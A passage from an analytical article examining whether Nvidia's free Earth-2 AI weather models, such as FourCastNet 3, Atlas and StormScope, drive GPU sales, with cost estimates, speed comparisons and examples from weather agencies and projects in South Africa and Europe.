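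The team runs the model on Nvidia's H100 and A100 GPUs. Nvidia doesn't say how many chips the team uses or whether the university bought any of them for this project. The A100 came out in 2020, so the team may have used machines the university already had. The team now wants to set up the model at other sites. A forecast for one region needs little computing, so each new site would probably add only a few GPUs.

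Nvidia and Earthmover built the European storm pipeline as a demonstration for Nvidia's GTC conference in Berlin. It fetches only the satellite data that StormScope needs, runs the model on GPUs through Earth2Studio, and sends the results to cloud storage while the model is still running. Users can view the forecast as a map or search it like a database. Four of the six people who wrote Earthmover's account work for Nvidia, so the project is weak evidence of customer demand.

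Handling the data can cause much of the delay, so a forecaster who wants faster warnings may gain more from buying better storage than another GPU.

*Closing Africa's Early Warning Gap* (Ndlovu, 2026) reports the costs of a third project, which uses Atlas to make forecasts for South Africa and sends them to people through WhatsApp. Atlas runs four times a day on one rented GH200, a chip that combines an Nvidia GPU with an ordinary processor. Renting the GH200 costs $1.49 an hour, or about $1,088 a month. With the database and the servers that answer users, the whole system costs $1,430 to $1,730 a month.

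Ndlovu compares this with a network of 30 weather radars, which would cost at least 2,000 times as much over five years. But a radar shows where rain is falling now, while Atlas forecasts the weather on a grid of about 28 kilometres, too coarse to show a single thunderstorm. Ndlovu also reports that the South African Weather Service issued accurate warnings before the floods of January 2026, and that the failure was in getting people to act on them. The WhatsApp messages may therefore matter more than the new forecast.

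One GPU can serve many users, which is discouraging for Nvidia. Atlas forecasts the weather for the whole planet, so adding users in South Africa requires more ordinary servers but no more GPUs. Ndlovu estimates that seven southern African countries could share a single GPU, at a total cost of about $22,000 a year.

Companies can rent GPUs in the same way. DTN, which sells weather information to businesses, used Earth2Studio to set up FourCastNet on GPUs in Amazon's cloud, AWS. AWS says typical jobs can need as few as one GPU. When DTN's forecast finishes, another customer can use the same GPUs.

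### Sovereign forecasting

Nvidia would sell more chips if each country ran its own weather models instead of sharing forecasts. On its product page, Nvidia presents Earth-2 as a way to build "sovereign AI weather systems", which agencies can run on their own machines without depending on a foreign forecast provider.

This is part of Nvidia's broader pitch to governments. *Nvidia pitches national AI factories for governments* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company recommends training models on local data, developing local skills and building locally owned "AI factories", its name for data centres that run AI. Nvidia argues that countries can then keep their data and models under their own rules.

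Weather agencies had similar reasons for owning computers long before Earth-2. Michael Hawkins, ECMWF's head of computing systems, said that weather forecasting can't treat computing as a "best-effort resource", because forecasts have to go out on time every day. *Why ECMWF needs both supercomputing and cloud services* (Modigliani, Palkovič and colleagues, 2026) also gives European control as a reason for keeping the machines on site. But ECMWF reserves a quarter of its computing for its member and partner states, and presents this as a way for smaller services to use machines they couldn't build alone. So European countries have been willing to share a supercomputer as long as they also share control of it.

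The South African system runs on a GPU in the Washington area and starts its forecasts from GFS data supplied by the US agency NOAA. A fully sovereign system would need local chips and its own source of initial conditions.

Sovereignty may still bring in only modest chip sales from weather alone. In *A Change in the Weather*, Nvidia counts more than 180 weather modelling centres that use powerful computers. If 180 centres each bought eight GPUs at an assumed $40,000 apiece, they would spend about $58 million. That is less than the $83 million in extra chip spending needed to repay the cost of one model in the earlier example.

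### What "1,000 times faster" compares

AI reduces the computing that each forecast needs, which could hurt Nvidia's chip sales. Mike Pritchard of Nvidia told Reuters that "once trained, AI is 1,000 times faster". A weather service that switched to AI and made the same number of forecasts as before could use a much smaller computer.

Pritchard was comparing AI with conventional ensemble forecasts, but Nellis's report doesn't specify the models or the machines. Nvidia's published figures vary widely:

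- In 2022, Kurth and colleagues reported that FourCastNet was five orders of magnitude faster than physics-based forecasting, or about 100,000 times.
- Nvidia says CorrDiff adds local detail up to 500 times faster than traditional methods.
- FourCastNet 3 is 60 times faster than ECMWF's ensemble, according to Nvidia's *FourCastNet 3 Enables Fast and Accurate Large Ensemble Weather Forecasting*.
- The Israeli service's 90% saving means that CorrDiff was ten times faster than the older model.

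These figures cover different tasks on different computers. For example, Nvidia compared a 51-member ECMWF ensemble on Intel's Broadwell processors with a 1,000-member FourCastNet ensemble on four A100 GPUs. Broadwell dates from the mid-2010s, so part of the difference comes from newer hardware. FourCastNet also uses a coarser grid than ECMWF's current ensemble and predicts fewer variables.

Speed figures can also understate the reduction in computing. If a supercomputer takes an hour to run a forecast on thousands of processors and a single GPU runs its version in a minute, the GPU is 60 times faster and also uses far less hardware. On the other hand, most speed figures leave out the work of training the model and preparing the initial conditions, which makes the reduction look larger than it is.

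Nvidia's energy claims need the same care. It says CorrDiff is 10,000 times more energy-efficient than the methods it replaces. It also says FourCastNet produced 1,000 three-week forecasts with a tenth of the time and a thousandth of the energy that a single ensemble used to require. If the older ensemble had 50 members, each FourCastNet forecast was about 200 times faster than each older one.

Training adds little to total energy use. Pathak and colleagues estimated that training FourCastNet took about as much energy as running one 10-day, 50-member forecast with ECMWF's physics-based model. An agency that replaced that ensemble with FourCastNet could save as much energy in a day or so as the training used.

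### More forecasts from each chip

Pritchard answers that users will run far more forecasts. Insurers want to know about rare disasters, and a small ensemble may not contain any. "And insurance companies are running like 10,000-member ensembles," Pritchard told Nellis, without naming the companies. AXA, the insurance group on Nvidia's list, was generating thousands of hypothetical hurricanes, but as research.

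An AI ensemble of 10,000 members is 200 times as large as a conventional ensemble of 50. If each AI member takes a thousandth of the computing of a physics-based one, the larger ensemble still needs only a fifth as much computing as the conventional one. AI would require more computing only if the user ran more than 50,000 members.

Nvidia can gain even if total computing falls, because most weather agencies run their physics-based models on ordinary processors from other companies. Suppose an agency replaces a $10 million computer that uses those processors with $2 million of GPUs. The agency spends 80% less, but Nvidia gains $2 million in sales. Many agencies will keep their physics-based models, as ECMWF and NOAA have, and buy GPUs in addition.

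Research on huge ensembles gives a better idea of how much computing users might want. In *Huge Ensembles Part II*, Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024) made 7,424 forecasts, each 15 days long, for every day of June, July and August 2023, the hottest summer on record at the time. The team, which included Nvidia staff, used 29 separately trained versions of SFNO, an earlier Nvidia model, and ran each from 256 slightly different starting states of the atmosphere.

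They made the ensemble this large to capture very unlikely weather. If the forecasts follow a bell curve, an ensemble of 50 will usually include a member about 2.5 standard deviations from the average. Reaching four standard deviations takes about 7,000 members. The huge ensemble captured heat extremes that smaller ones missed and estimated their probability more precisely. But it can't correct a fault that all 29 networks share, because more members would repeat it.

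The forecasts for one start date took 45 minutes on 256 A100s, or about 1.55 GPU-minutes per member. The forecasts for the whole summer took 18,432 GPU-hours. That would cost about $27,000 at $1.49 an hour, the price of the South African GPU, or about $55,000 at the $3 assumed earlier.

In *Predict Extreme Weather Events in Minutes Without a Supercomputer*, Nvidia says the method needs much less computing power and money than conventional forecasting. The researchers used a supercomputer, Perlmutter in California, to make the full set of forecasts, but someone who wants only a few hundred for one heatwave could manage with much less computing power.

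Storage may limit the size of ensembles before the cost of GPUs does. Mahesh and colleagues saved only 12 variables, but each day's ensemble filled 21 terabytes, and the whole summer's filled about two petabytes. A user who ran 10,000 forecasts four times a day and saved the same variables would fill about 113 terabytes daily.

The researchers suggest sharing the model and its starting conditions instead of the finished forecasts, so that other scientists can recreate the members they need. This would save disk space, but each user would need GPU time to recreate a forecast, which could help Nvidia.

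### How many GPUs would heavy users need?

Suppose a user runs 10,000 ensemble members four times a day, and each 15-day member takes one minute on one GPU. The user then needs 40,000 GPU-minutes a day. One GPU supplies 1,440, so the user needs about 28 GPUs, which would cost about $1.1 million at an assumed price of $40,000 each.

A thousand such users would spend about $1.1 billion. That equals 1.6% of the quarterly revenue Nvidia reported in February 2026 ($68.1 billion) and about 1% of the revenue it reported in November for its latest quarter ($115.8 billion). Users wouldn't buy new chips every quarter, however. If the GPUs lasted four years, sales would average $280 million a year, or 0.06% of Nvidia's annual revenue at the latest quarter's rate.

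One minute per member is close to the measured speed of FourCastNet 3, which makes a 60-day forecast in under four minutes on one H100. Atlas is much slower. In tests by Kossaifi and colleagues, the most accurate version took 94 seconds for each six-hour step on one A100, or 94 minutes for a 15-day forecast. The version trained on CRPS took 3.3 seconds per step.

| Model and chip | GPU-minutes per 15-day member | GPUs for 10,000 members four times a day | Cost of GPUs per user |
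|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet 3 on H100 | Under 1 | Up to 28 | Up to $1.1 million |
| SFNO on A100 | 1.55 | 43 | $1.7 million |
| Atlas, CRPS version, on A100 | 3.3 | 92 | $3.7 million |
| Atlas, most accurate version, on A100 | 94 | 2,611 | $104 million |

With the slowest model, a thousand users would spend $104 billion, nearly as much as Nvidia's total revenue last quarter. At that price, users would instead choose a faster model or run fewer members. Nvidia has published a much faster version of Atlas since those tests, and newer chips would shorten the times for all the models tested on the A100.

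A more realistic comparison is an ordinary ensemble of 50 forecasts, run four times a day. With the most accurate version of Atlas, this would need about 13 A100s, which would cost $520,000. With FourCastNet 3, one H100 could make the same number of forecasts in less than three and a half hours a day. If all 180 modelling centres ran that version of Atlas, they would need about $94 million of GPUs. With FourCastNet 3, they would need $7.2 million, or $14.4 million if each kept a spare.

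Assuming a thousand heavy users is very generous. That is more than five times the number of modelling centres and about 70 times the number of organisations on Nvidia's January list. Insurers also have little reason to run 10,000 members four times a day, because they mostly want to know how likely a disaster is over the coming year or longer, which doesn't change every six hours. One 10,000-member run with FourCastNet 3 takes at most 167 GPU-hours, or about $250 at the South African rental price.

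At that price, the assumed $40,000 looks high for a chip of that generation. A GH200 rented all the time at $1.49 an hour brings in about $13,000 a year, so it takes about three years to bring in $40,000, and the cloud company also has to pay for electricity, buildings and staff. Nvidia's sales would therefore probably be lower than the figures in the table.

### Training, finer grids and physics-based models

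Training accounts for a larger share of chip demand from organisations that run fewer forecasts. ECMWF's AIFS ENS v2 took roughly 5,400 GPU-hours to train. A user running 10,000 FourCastNet 3 forecasts four times a day would use that much computing in about eight days, but one running 50 forecasts four times a day would take more than four years.

If a thousand organisations each trained a model of that size once a year, they would need about 620 GPUs running all year, worth $25 million at $40,000 each. Failed experiments could make both figures several times larger. Ensembles such as the one Mahesh and colleagues built would add more, because they use many separately trained networks.

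Finer grids could increase demand much further. A global grid with five-kilometre spacing has 25 times as many points as one with 25-kilometre spacing. If computing rose in proportion, a FourCastNet 3 forecast would take up to 25 minutes instead of one, and a heavy user would need nearly 700 GPUs, costing about $28 million. A 25-kilometre grid is far too coarse to predict whether one property will flood, but an insurer could use CorrDiff to sharpen only the few hundred most dangerous forecasts, and only over the area it insures. That would need far less computing than a fine global grid.

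Physics-based models, which mostly run on ordinary processors, may be a bigger market for Nvidia than AI weather models. Nvidia counts 983,040 processor cores at ECMWF and more than 1.5 million at Britain's Met Office, whose supercomputer uses 2.7 megawatts. The 28 GPUs in the earlier example would use about 20 kilowatts at 700 watts each, not counting cooling.

Agencies can rewrite these models to run on GPUs, which Nvidia says can make them up to 24 times faster. Oliver Fuhrer, head of numerical prediction at MeteoSwiss, the Swiss weather service, described Nvidia's GPUs as an alternative to ordinary processors that helps the agency stay within its power budget. Nvidia also sells to this market under the Earth-2 name. In *Earth-2*, it describes "accelerated systems" for kilometre-scale climate simulations and for training and running AI.

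Physics-based models can cost much more to run than AI models such as FourCastNet 3. NOAA's current supercomputing contract is worth up to $505 million over ten years. If 180 centres spent an average of $5 million a year on physics-based forecasting, about a tenth of NOAA's annual maximum, the total would be $900 million a year. If they moved all of this work to GPUs and half the money went to Nvidia, the company would receive $450 million a year. That is more than it would get from a thousand heavy users of FourCastNet 3, but only about 0.1% of its revenue. The average budget and Nvidia's share are both guesses.

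This market also makes free AI models risky for Nvidia. An agency that planned to move its physics-based model to GPUs might decide that one of Nvidia's free AI models, running on a few chips, was good enough, and Nvidia would lose a large order.

### What would link the free models to purchases?

A list of users can't show that Earth-2 sold any chips. Better evidence would be a public tender or contract in which an agency says it is buying GPUs to run Earth-2. Nvidia could also match its records of who uses the models to its sales records, and publish what those customers bought before and after they started using them. It would need to compare their purchases with those of similar agencies that chose other models, because nearly everyone has been buying more AI chips.

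No public tender or contract of this kind appears to exist so far. Nvidia gave no figure for weather sales in the financial results it published a month after the launch.

The South African system comes closest to a direct link between Earth-2 and chip sales. Ndlovu rented a GPU to run Atlas for about $13,000 a year. But the cloud company may already have owned the chip, in which case Nvidia sold nothing new. Ndlovu could also have run another free model on the same GPU, or used ECMWF's free finished forecasts without renting one. If Ndlovu would otherwise have used those forecasts, Atlas created a little demand for GPU time.

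Some purchases of Nvidia chips for weather and climate research also have no stated link to Earth-2. DKRZ, the German climate computing centre, has ordered a supercomputer with Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips from Bull, according to ServerNews' *В Германии появится суперкомпьютер на базе NVIDIA GB200 Grace Blackwell* (2026). DKRZ plans to start using it in 2028. The machine's name, HLRE-5, marks it as the fifth in a series, so DKRZ would probably have bought a new computer even if Nvidia had released no weather models. There is no sign that Earth-2 influenced the choice of chips, though it could have.

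At Colorado State University, StormScope may have given existing chips more work without leading to any new orders.

The US National Weather Service could provide a clearer test, because it is part of NOAA, whose budgets and contracts are largely public. If the weather service runs Earth-2 every day, NOAA may have to add GPUs to the AMD-based machines it plans to rent from Google. Its contracts could then show how many GPUs it rented and for which models.
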